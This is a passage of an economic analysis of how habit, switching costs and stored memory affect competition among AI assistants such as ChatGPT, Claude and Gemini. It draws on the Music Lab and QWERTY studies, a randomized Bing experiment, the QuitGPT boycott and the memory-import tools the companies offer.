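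They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, the website ranked them by downloads, and inequality and unpredictability increased. This comparison is weaker than the one between worlds because the mix of participants also changed, from 36% female in the first run to 74% in the second. The researchers doubted that this made much difference.

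A follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants in all, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false figures to new participants. Most songs then gained or lost real popularity in line with those figures, but the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

The experiments are good evidence that other people's choices can create a lead, but weaker evidence of how long a lead lasts among AI assistants. Each participant took part only once, so nobody could form a habit, and a song does not improve when more people download it. Trying the wrong song also takes a few minutes and has no later consequences, whereas people who choose an assistant use it repeatedly and can find out that it is bad.

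### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Economists have argued for four decades about the market for typewriter keyboards, a real market that nobody can rerun. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued from its history that accidents can lock a market into the wrong standard. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and machines with other layouts were arriving. Touch typing then developed on Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers bought the keyboard that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Retraining a typist was expensive but changing a machine's layout was becoming cheap, so rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David compared the process to a Pólya urn with increasing returns. As evidence that a better layout existed, he cited a 1940s US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on August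 Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. Their Reason article *Typing Errors* (1996) described flaws in a Navy report on Dvorak keyboards. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their speed rose by 75%. A comparison group of 18 improved by only 28% with more QWERTY training, but the Navy calculated the two gains differently. It compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid part of the QWERTY group's progress. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself, according to a later investigator, Earle Strong.

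Strong ran his own test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who were practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis treat this as the most compelling evidence against Dvorak. It is good evidence that an employer should not retrain its staff, but weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn. More than 100 hours of retraining is a large switching cost, and David's argument depends on such costs. But for David to be right that the market made a mistake, Dvorak must also be clearly better, and that part of his case has held up badly.

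David (1999) defended his position in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* He objected that his critics assumed markets choose well unless somebody proves otherwise. Some of them argued that firms would have changed keyboards if the gain were real, which he considered circular. He also distinguished path dependence from market failure. To show path dependence, a historian must find a moment when several stable outcomes were possible and show that something other than their long-run merits selected one. Showing market failure requires further evidence that the process kept people from a better outcome. This distinction is fair, and it means an early lead could decide a market between two equally good products without making anyone worse off.

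The newest evidence concerns how QWERTY began. On early typewriters, neighbouring metal typebars jammed if a typist struck them in quick succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports a count of how often this could happen in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain. Typing the book would strike neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore very well suited to early typewriters. This undermines the account of QWERTY as an accident but doesn't explain why the layout survived once typewriters stopped jamming. ChatGPT could likewise have won its first users on merit and kept them later through habit, so evidence about how it took the lead cannot settle why it still leads.

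Laboratory experiments have given mixed results on whether people get stuck on a worse platform. In experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants played sixty rounds of competition between platforms and never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced this result but found that it disappeared when they changed the payoffs slightly. How easily people escape a worse platform seems to depend on details that may differ between laboratory and real markets.

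### First movers and the firms that disappeared

Another approach is to examine how early entrants fared across many markets, but firms that failed long ago drop out of the records. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) showed how much this matters. In the database that most earlier studies used, pioneers held about 29% of their markets, and almost half of them were market leaders. But the database contained only surviving businesses, and a single informant at each one decided whether it had been "one of the pioneers". Just over half of the informants said that theirs had been.

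Golder and Tellis instead read articles and books from the years when each product was new, covering about 500 brands in 50 categories. They could identify the first firm to sell the product in 36 categories. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand had ended, and only 11% still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10% with failures counted as zero and 19% among survivors alone, so leaving out the failures almost doubles the apparent advantage of being first. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the remaining gap with earlier studies to successful firms that those studies had wrongly labelled as pioneers.

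ChatGPT is closer to what Golder and Tellis call an early leader, the firm with the largest share when a market starts to grow quickly, than to a pioneer, because it was not the first chatbot. Early leaders entered 13 years later than pioneers on average but did much better. Of these early leaders, 53% still led, with a mean share of 28%. In categories that began after the Second World War, 44% still led.

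Those figures are a useful starting point for a forecast, but they don't show that being ahead caused the later success. Early leaders had by definition already done something right, and Golder and Tellis credit these firms' willingness to spend heavily on building the market. Their study did not separate such advantages from the effect of timing. ChatGPT has led for about four years, which is too short a record to stand out, since even pioneers in the post-war categories led for a median of five.

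### What a test on AI assistants would need

To detect habit, researchers would need to follow the same people across phones and computers, include those who quit, and find something other than taste that determined which assistant they used first. Apptopia followed users over time and compared them before and after they added a second assistant, but only on phones and without random assignment. Zou's survey covers only one month. Asking people which assistant they tried first would add some history, though that choice may reflect taste too.

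The QuitGPT campaign, like an outage, was a shock that had little to do with the quality of ChatGPT's answers. But the people who left selected themselves, and the campaign may have permanently changed their opinion of OpenAI. The companies have better data from outages. OpenAI has records of exactly when ChatGPT failed and who normally used it at that hour, but it cannot see what those people did in Gemini. A useful study would have to combine those records with a panel that covers rival products.

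A researcher would also need a measure of quality that is independent of popularity, like the one the Music Lab experiment got from listeners who couldn't see download counts. Blind comparisons, in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them, come close to such a measure. But they usually cover single answers, so they miss much of what makes an assistant pleasant to use every day.

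Testing whether size itself attracts new users requires several markets rather than one. Countries could serve as the parallel worlds, if the same products started there with different leads for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a legal delay to one product's launch. For products A and B, the urn with exponent α implies

log(new users of A / new users of B) = log(relative appeal) + α × log(existing users of A / existing users of B)

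If relative appeal is the same in every country, the slope across countries gives α. But relative appeal will vary, since a model may be better in some languages than in others, so the comparison works best between countries that share a language. It also requires counts of people joining each product, not the net totals that data firms publish.

Even a good comparison of countries would miss across-user learning, in which conversations with some users improve the model for others. If conversations in India improve a model also offered in Britain, the product becomes more appealing in both countries at once. The comparison would capture word of mouth and local tutorials, but researchers have to measure across-user learning in the models themselves.

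## Estimating how strongly habit holds consumers

One way to measure the strength of a habit is to ask how much better or cheaper a rival must be before someone leaves the assistant they are used to. No one seems to have published an experiment measuring this for AI assistants, but there is an unusually good one for search engines. Two surveys and a boycott of ChatGPT give some idea of how far its results apply to AI assistants.

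### Why attached customers may pay more, or less

Firms that know about habit set their prices with it in mind. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, modelled two firms that sell slightly different products over two periods. In the first period nobody is attached to either firm, so both keep prices low to win customers. In the second, those customers would lose something by switching, and the firms charge them more. Economists call the first motive investing and the second harvesting. Customers in the model expect the firm with more customers to charge more later, so a low price now tempts them less. As a result, prices can end up higher in both periods than they would be without switching costs.

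A two-period model separates the two motives, because companies have no customers to harvest in the first period and no future to invest in during the second. A real company usually offers old and new customers the same price, so it has to weigh the two motives against each other every month.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi showed in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009) that the motive to invest can win. In their model, which Dubé and colleagues set out in a 2006 draft, a customer's benefit from buying product j is

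U(j) = δ(j) − p(j) + γ × A(j) + λ × ε(j)

Here δ is the product's general appeal, p is its price, and ε is the customer's mood that day, while λ sets how much mood matters. A is 1 if the customer last bought product j and 0 otherwise, so γ is what the customer gives up by switching.

If moods don't matter and the products are equally good, switching costs raise prices only slightly. The firm with an attached customer can charge at most (1 − β)γ above cost in each period, where γ is the switching cost and β is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. With a switching cost of $30 and a β of 0.99 per month, the most it can add is 30 cents a month. If the firm charged more, a rival could give the customer $30 to move and earn the money back later.

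When customers' moods affect their choices, some switch despite the cost, so a rival has a fair chance of winning them with a price cut. The current supplier expects this and keeps its own price down. In one of the researchers' examples, the switching cost was six times the cost of making the product and customers stayed loyal 77% of the time, yet average prices were lower than they would have been without switching costs. Prices exceeded that level only when the switching cost passed eight times the production cost. When the firms ignored the future, prices rose with every increase in the switching cost, which confirms that the motive to invest was holding prices down.

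Dubé and colleagues then estimated real switching costs from several hundred American households' purchases of orange juice and margarine between 1993 and 1995. A household that usually buys one brand may try another during a sale. If it keeps buying the second brand after the sale ends, the first purchase of that brand has probably changed the household's behaviour. The estimated switching costs were between 15% and 60% of the product's price. In the 2009 article, simulated prices were as much as 18% lower with switching costs than without, and they did not rise even when switching costs were about as large as the price.

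One reason to be careful about applying this to ChatGPT is its size. According to *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, when firms are unequal enough, higher switching costs raise current prices and slow the market's movement towards equal shares. They make competition fiercer only later, as the firms become more alike.

The other is that switching costs may be larger than they are for margarine. Until May 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free phone provider lost its 800 number. Brian Viard's *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices when the numbers became portable. Giving up a number that appears in every advertisement is a much larger switching cost than trying a new margarine, so both findings fit a pattern in which small switching costs lower prices and large ones raise them. Leaving an AI assistant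 after a week is more like changing margarine, but it may become more like giving up the phone number once the assistant has stored two years of the user's history.

### How long a rival's advantage has to last

Suppose a user values the effort of moving to a new assistant at $30. If the rival is worth b dollars a month more to them and will stay better for T months, moving pays only if

b × T > 30

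If the advantage lasts a year, the rival has to be worth $2.50 a month more to justify switching. If it lasts three months, the rival has to be worth $10 a month more, which is half the price of a $20 subscription. The OECD's finding that a model stays on the price-performance frontier for only a few months suggests that the three-month case is more realistic. Rapid progress can therefore help protect a market leader, because users who expect their own assistant to catch up within a few months have little reason to switch.

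This protection is much weaker when people use both products. They have already paid the $30, so even a small advantage is enough for them to move a task from one to the other.

The same arithmetic limits how far a company can go in showing ads to its free users and restricting their usage. Zou had respondents choose between hypothetical plans and estimated that they valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month. At that value, moving to an otherwise identical rival without sponsored answers would make up for a $30 switching cost in less than five months. However, people's hypothetical choices may not match what they do, and the calculation assumes that they compare products at all.

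### What users report about their own loyalty

Zou, who works for the commercial analytics firm Profound, surveyed 1,999 people. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but far fewer relied on more than one. Respondents had used an average of 2.9 assistants in the past month, calculated by adding up the shares who had used each service. But when asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, they named only about 1.6 different assistants on average. Most multi-homing therefore involves assistants that people open occasionally but do not rely on.

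Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found a very similar average of 2.83 assistants per active user over six months. Their 170 respondents were more technical, since the researchers recruited mainly through Reddit communities and professional networks, and about four in five used AI chat every day. Awan and colleagues conclude from this that switching costs are negligible because users can open another browser tab, but the survey did not measure those costs. People with several assistants can easily move a task from one to another, but may still open the same one out of habit.

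Smaller platforms retain users for particular tasks, as Claude does for coding, and Zou also found that Microsoft Copilot's share of work tasks was roughly twice its share of personal ones. This could mean that people choose the best tool for each job, or that they learned to do each job with a certain tool and never reconsidered. In Copilot's case, an employer may have decided for them, since users buy only 28% of its paid plans themselves. People who mainly used Claude gave habit the lowest rating as a reason for their choice (3.3 out of 5) and the assistant's fit with their needs the highest (4.0). These ratings are self-reported, and people may not notice their habits. Zou does not determine how much of the pattern comes from fit rather than habit.

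*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the 100 ChatGPT users whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, while the 39 who had started with another assistant rated it at 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants against the first one they knew. If so, being a user's first assistant would add 1.34 points to satisfaction, far more than the differences between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which all scored about 3.8.

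There are other explanations, however. Someone who started with Claude may have chosen it because it suited them better, and would have liked ChatGPT less whichever they tried first. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it have had years to quit, and those who did don't appear in its ratings. More than half of ChatGPT's users in the sample had been with it for over 18 months. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and also that a survey taken at one time cannot establish the cause.

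They also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would move to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. If they did as they said, ChatGPT's revenue from them would fall by about a quarter, even if everyone who downgraded kept paying the old price (0.435 × 1.25 + 0.217 = 0.76), so raising prices would be a bad way to profit from their loyalty. But the survey may overstate how many would downgrade or leave, because the question makes everyone think about the price, while many people barely glance at a renewal notice.

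### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* by changing people's search engines at random. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google.

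The researchers divided the Google users into four groups. The control group only learned how to change their bookmarks. The active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received instructions for setting it. The researchers offered the bonus group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which this group had to make the same active choice. They offered the default-change group $10 to switch to Bing for two days and did not remind them to switch back.

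Only 1.2% of the active-choice group moved to Bing, so very few people had wanted to leave Google but not got round to it. In the bonus group, 58% switched for $10, and a third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing when the payments ended. In the last week of the experiment, two months after it began, Bing had 22% of searches in the bonus group, including those by people who had refused the offer, and 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had made an active choice, but the people who switched in the bonus group made theirs after two weeks of using Bing.

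Among those who stayed with Bing and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give several reasons). The first reason is the correction of a mistaken belief and the second is a new habit. The researchers cannot tell how much each contributed, but they found that the split made almost no difference to their predictions of market shares. It does matter for how long a lead lasts, because a user who has learned that a rival is good will probably remember it, while a habit can form again around the old product.

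The default-change group shows what happens when nobody asks people to choose. Of those who took the $10, 46% were still using Bing two months later, although the deal required only two days. In the exit survey, 42% of those who had kept Bing said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model where the share of users who leave their default search engine is

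(1 − φ) × S(perceived quality difference − switching cost)

φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider, and S is the fraction of the rest whose personal tastes favour the alternative enough to make them move. They estimated a switching cost of less than half a cent per two weeks, which is practically nothing, but put φ at 34%. A rival cannot win over such people by being $2.50 or even $10 a month better, because they never make the comparison. For everyone else, preferences varied enormously. An offer of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share to 31%, while $25 raised it only to 74%.

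The researchers then used the model to predict what would happen in the whole US desktop market under different conditions.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in users' benefit, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Market as it is | 88.9% | none |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good the alternative is | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Both, with no switching costs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
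| Chrome asks new users to choose | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

The fourth row comes closest to separating habit from preference. If every obstacle were removed, Google would lose 13 of its 89 percentage points of market share, so about 85% of its share reflects what people would choose anyway. Active choice alone would slightly help Google, because some people who prefer it stay with Bing on Microsoft's Edge browser out of inertia. Inertia protects whichever product a person already has, including the weaker one. Correct information alone would shift only 9 points, because many people who would want to switch would never get round to it.

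Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing access to Google's data would have little effect, raising the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate comes from Bing's own records. Users also respond weakly to better results. When the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, but the estimated effect of sharing data stayed small when they assumed the strongest user response their data allowed.

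The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Bing supplied the data on its searches. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, but another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### How far the search results apply to assistants

Google's main protection was its users' lack of experience with rivals, and ChatGPT has less of that protection. Before the experiment, Google users made 98% of their searches on Google. By contrast, most of Zou's respondents had used Gemini in the past month, so they already have some idea of what it can do. Only 34% had used Claude, whose position is closer to Bing's. Claude ranked among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. This 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant,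 and ChatGPT's was 24 points.

Zou notes that the gap might exist because people who already trust Claude are the ones who adopt it. The search experiment makes it more plausible that using Claude leads people to trust it, since people paid to try Bing raised their opinion of it by more than half a standard deviation. If the same is true of assistants, the smaller ones would gain more from getting people to try them than from a slightly better model that only their own users will notice.

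Inattention is probably weaker for a stand-alone assistant than for a search engine. Someone can type into a browser's address bar for years without noticing which company answers, but has to pick out ChatGPT's icon to open it. An assistant built into a phone or an office program is more like the address bar. The small effect of poor results may not carry over to assistants either. A search engine that puts the right link fifth delays its user by a few seconds, while faulty code from an assistant can take an afternoon to fix.

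### The QuitGPT exits

The QuitGPT campaign, which called on people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, gained attention after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on February 28. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the deal was worth $200 million. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reported that Anthropic had refused similar terms over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

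Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports Sensor Tower's figures on what followed. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day from Friday's level, and from February 28 to March 3 they averaged 200% above the previous month's level. Lee doesn't say how many people deleted the app, and the number may have been small. If 0.1% of users delete it on an ordinary day, four days at three times that rate would mean an extra 0.8% of users deleting it. Those users could also still use the website.

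ChatGPT's daily app users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday of the announcement and another 5% on Sunday. The app presumably loses some users every weekend because people use it for work and school, but Lee does not give the usual drop. Compared with Monday, February 23, daily users were down only 2%, while visits to the website were down 17%. The weekend may explain part of those falls too. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% the next Monday.

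Claude grew quickly over the same days, but from a much smaller base than ChatGPT's. It reached the top of the US App Store on Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier, and its daily American users grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on successive days, or 27% in total. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so 27% growth for Claude equals 0.45% of ChatGPT's audience. In the United States the ratio was nearer 30 by Apptopia's January figures, which would raise that share to 0.9%. Even if every new Claude user had left ChatGPT for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 1% of its daily users that weekend.

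The campaign's own count is proportionally no larger. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says more than 1.2 million people had joined the boycott. That is about 0.13% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February, and some who joined may never have used it or have kept using it. The Robert H. Smith School of Business describes "millions of users" moving towards Claude but gives no source for the number.

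Of the other 99%, habit held only the users who wanted to leave but stayed, and nobody seems to have counted them. Many users may not have heard about the deal, and others may not have minded it. Leaving was also easier than usual, because the news coverage named an alternative and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing memories from other assistants.

For those who left, the boycott resembled the two weeks with Bing because it gave them a reason to try a product they might otherwise have ignored. If they behaved like the people in the search experiment, about a third would have stayed with Claude once the anger had passed. Claude's share of American daily app users was still rising in April, according to Apptopia, so the newcomers did not all go back within weeks. But Claude was attracting people for other reasons by then, so some of the March arrivals may have left.

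## Estimating what users lose when they leave their history behind

A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude leaves behind a history that ChatGPT uses to tailor its answers. The loss depends on how much of that history the user can transfer and how quickly the new assistant learns the rest.

### What an assistant stores about its user

Most of an assistant's information about a particular user is stored outside the model. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) distinguish knowledge encoded in a model's parameters during training from separate stores, such as conversation logs and user profiles. When a user asks a question, the software searches these stores for relevant items and adds them to the model's input. A rival's model could in principle use the same input.

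According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are details, such as a peanut allergy, that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that it saves on its own. Custom instructions are the user's standing directions, such as a request for British spelling. ChatGPT also builds a broader picture of the user from past chats and updates it as their circumstances change.

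Users can read and correct a summary of this picture, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The table shows what a ChatGPT user with a personal account can do with each kind of stored information.

| What ChatGPT uses | Can the user see it? | Can the user export it? | Can a rival use it? |
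|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Yes, in settings | Yes, by asking ChatGPT to write them out | Yes, Claude and Gemini both import them |
| Old conversations | Yes | Yes, as a ZIP file | Gemini imports them whole; Claude needs a summary |
| Inferred profile | Partly, through the summary | Only what ChatGPT writes down | Only that part |
| Uploaded files | Yes | The user usually has the originals | Yes, after a new upload |
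| Custom instructions | Yes | Yes, by copying the text | Yes, though another model may follow them differently |
| Connected accounts | Yes | The data stay with Gmail or another provider | Yes, if the rival supports the app and the user grants access again |

The inferred profile is the hardest of these to move, and OpenAI has been giving it a larger role. ChatGPT's older memory system was an explicit list of facts, which is easy to copy. The newer one keeps updating a broader summary, which probably improves answers but is harder to copy in full.

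Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude can keep a free ChatGPT account and look up old conversations there. They mainly lose the automatic use of that history in new answers.

### The argument that memory locks users in

Dorri and Zwick argue that an assistant with a long memory gives its maker power over the user, because the company keeps a detailed record of their past interactions while the user forgets most of them. Users come to depend on the assistant to remember what they decided or promised, but it does not depend on them in the same way. Each month of use adds to what they would lose by leaving. Some of the loss may be emotional, if the history includes intimate disclosures or routines for coping with stress. Dorri and Zwick therefore expect this one-sided memory to raise switching costs and the leading firms' share of use, but less so where users can take their histories with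 them.

Brcic (2025) claims in *The Memory Wars* that an assistant's value to a user grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory. He bases this on an analogy with Metcalfe's law, which ties a network's value to the number of possible connections between its members. A network of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs and a network of 200 has 19,900, so under the law, doubling the membership roughly quadruples the value. Brcic suggests that the value of memories might grow in the same way, or even exponentially, because an assistant can draw insights from any combination of them.

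Both papers are conceptual and contain no measurements. Brcic's direct evidence is personal experience. For complex tasks, the author preferred the assistant they had the most history with. But a user may have built up more history with an assistant because it was better at complex tasks from the start.

The network analogy is also doubtful. Any two people with telephones might want to talk to each other, but an assistant will hardly ever need to combine a user's shoe size with their views on semicolons. Facts also go out of date as people change jobs and finish projects. If an assistant learns *a* useful facts a month and a fraction *d* of its stock becomes useless each month, the useful stock after *t* months is

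M(t) = (a / d) × (1 − (1 − d)ᵗ)

If the assistant gains ten useful facts a month and 5% of the facts it holds go out of date each month, it will hold about 92 useful facts after one year and 142 after two, but never more than 200. The switching cost still rises with every month of use, as both papers predict, but by less each month.

Memory may even drive some users away. Dorri and Zwick expect people's well-being to rise with a moderate amount of memory and to fall once an assistant keeps years of material from many parts of their lives. Someone who finds that unsettling has a reason to switch to an assistant that has no record of them.

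### Measurements that are still missing

Brcic lists what researchers would have to measure, including how long a new platform takes to perform as well as the old one and how many users a platform keeps with and without memory. Nobody seems to have published either figure for a consumer assistant. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls saved context the main challenge in switching because there is little else to learn, but this is a journalist's judgement about two products.

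A comparison between ChatGPT and Claude would not settle the matter, since the models differ as well as the memories. Researchers could instead compare accounts on the same assistant. Volunteers would ask the same questions in their usual ChatGPT account, in a new account that has only an exported summary of their history, and in a chat with no personal information at all. (ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" setting that would serve for the last of these.) The volunteers would then rate the answers without knowing which was which. If Q is the average rating, the share of memory's benefit that the summary recovers is

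R = (Q with summary − Q with nothing) / (Q with full history − Q with nothing)

If the ratings were 8 with the full history, 7.5 with the summary and 6 with neither, the summary would recover 75% of the benefit of the full history. Almost equal ratings would mean that memory did little to improve the answers, however much data the company had stored.

Measuring how memory affects retention requires a longer experiment, which only the companies can run properly. OpenAI could give memory to a random half of its new users and count how many in each half remained after a year. Comparing existing customers who have different memory settings is a poor substitute. For example, OpenAI leaves its newer memory system off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but hospitals differ from other customers in too many ways for a fair comparison.

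### Moving a history in late 2026

The move from ChatGPT to Claude is the simplest. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users paste into ChatGPT to get a list of everything it has stored or learned about them, in the users' own words where possible. They copy the answer into a box in Claude's settings and click "Add to memory". Claude extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries, which users can check.

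Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that importing memories takes less than a minute and that a user's first conversation "feels like your hundredth." But its instructions describe imports as experimental and warn that Claude may fail to take in some memories and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Someone who mostly talked to ChatGPT about family or health could therefore lose more than a programmer would.

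Some of the history may be lost before it reaches Claude, because ChatGPT has to write the list. The prompt includes instructions to leave nothing out and to confirm that the list is complete. But ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, so it may omit things and wrongly confirm that the list is complete.

Google offers a similar copy-and-paste method for Gemini, and a separate way to transfer whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user requests an export in ChatGPT's settings, downloads a ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini, which adds the old chats to its own list, where the user can continue them. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that the file can take up to seven days to arrive and that the download link expires within 24 hours. Gemini accepts five files a day of up to 5 GB each and may need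 another day to process them.

In April 2026 Google did not offer either route in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, or to people with work or school accounts. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) still promoted both routes in November.

Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. A person who uploads two years of ChatGPT conversations gives Google interaction data that its main rival collected. If such data improve a model much, an import tool helps a challenger improve its model as well as gain a customer.

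Moving from Claude to ChatGPT takes six steps and the reverse takes two, according to *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026), a hands-on guide in the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*. The user has to request an export on a computer, since Claude's phone apps do not offer one. The exported file contains only download links, so the user must open it and find the right link to download the conversations. Claude then condenses them into a memory file, which the user uploads to ChatGPT with a request to save the useful facts one by one. The remaining steps move writing preferences and "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. Whichever way the user moves, the old conversations do not reappear as chats in the new assistant.

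These obstacles are not necessarily attempts to trap customers, since OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* describes similar losses for a user who moves from one ChatGPT account to another. In the new account, ChatGPT can refer to the exported conversations as a file within a single chat, but memories and custom instructions do not transfer. People with business accounts have even less control, because ChatGPT Business and Enterprise offer no self-service export, and in Claude's team plans only the organisation's primary owner can export data.

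OpenAI has made switching much easier for programmers. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* describes a tool that finds a rival coding agent's files on the user's computer and imports its instructions, settings, skills and last 30 days of sessions. The technology site Kocpc reported in August that the tool had come to the ChatGPT desktop app, where it also imports project memories from Anthropic's Claude Code and can keep importing later changes. This also makes multi-homing easier, because a programmer can keep using both products without teaching each one everything.

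The companies seem to make switching to their products easiest where they have the most to gain. Anthropic and Google, which trail ChatGPT among consumers, have built tools for importing general memories. OpenAI built its most thorough importer for coding, where Claude is a close competitor.

In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion committed in an open letter, Interoperable Context, to common standards that let users move instructions, skills and documents from one agent to another. They excluded conversation histories, memories and personalization, on the grounds that users and platforms may reasonably expect these to stay private. This is the data a consumer would find hardest to replace. Privacy is a good reason not to pass it to other companies by default, but it does little to justify stopping users from moving their own. Neither Google nor Anthropic had signed the letter.

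### What takes minutes and what takes months

A hypothetical self-employed physiotherapist has used ChatGPT every day for two years and now moves to Claude. The figures below are invented, but they help separate the quick part of the move from the slow part.

| What she has to replace | How she replaces it | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 saved facts and instructions | Imports them and checks the list | 10 minutes |
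| 20 files | Uploads them again | 10 minutes |
| 4 connected accounts | Signs in and grants access | 10 minutes |
| 30 preferences that nobody wrote down | Corrects Claude when it gets one wrong | 60 minutes, spread over months |

If she values her time at $20 an hour, the 90 minutes cost her $30, the same switching cost as in the earlier example. Without the import tool, she would have to restate the 60 facts herself, at a minute each, and the move would take 140 minutes. The tool therefore saves her about a third of the cost.

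The unwritten preferences might be that she likes exercise sheets in a certain order, or wants a firmer tone with patients who miss appointments. Suppose 20 of them concern routine work, and each has an even chance of coming up in any given week. The other ten concern things like her tax return, and each has a 1 in 52 chance of coming up. If one correction is enough, and a preference comes up with probability *p* each week, the chance that Claude has learned it after *w* weeks is

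1 − (1 − p)ʷ

After four weeks Claude has learned an average of 19.5 of the 30 preferences. After a year it has learned 26.4, so the other eleven months add only about seven. Those last preferences rarely come up, so Claude learns them slowly and she seldom notices that they are missing. ChatGPT took two years to gather its information about her, but a rival can replace most of that information's everyday value in a month.

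The example would understate the loss for someone midway through a long project. A novelist's chats may contain hundreds of decisions about plot and character, any of which could matter in the next chapter. A short summary would lose many of them, so a full import of old conversations is worth much more to the novelist than to the physiotherapist.

A new assistant can also learn about a person from records that the old one never had. Google's *Make the switch* explains that Gemini can use a person's Gmail, Photos and Search history if they allow it. If someone has used Gmail for ten years and ChatGPT for two, Gemini may have more information about them from the first day than ChatGPT does. That makes ChatGPT easier to leave, though it could later make Google harder to leave.

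### Personal agents and the permissions they need

Personal agents add a different kind of switching cost because they act for the user between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes Dots as assistants with their own computer and access to the apps a user connects. A dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers and learns how the user likes to work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or, with the user's approval, starting a refund request when a recent purchase becomes cheaper. Meta's Muse is a competing agent.

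A user who changes agents has to set up such routines again and decide what the new agent may do without asking. Copying a routine's text is easy, but it doesn't transfer the access the routine needs. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that when one user shares a scheduled task with another, the task leaves out the creator's memories, files and connected-app credentials, and the recipient has to use their own permissions. Leaving out credentials makes sense for security, because anyone who obtained a file containing working credentials could get into the owner's accounts.

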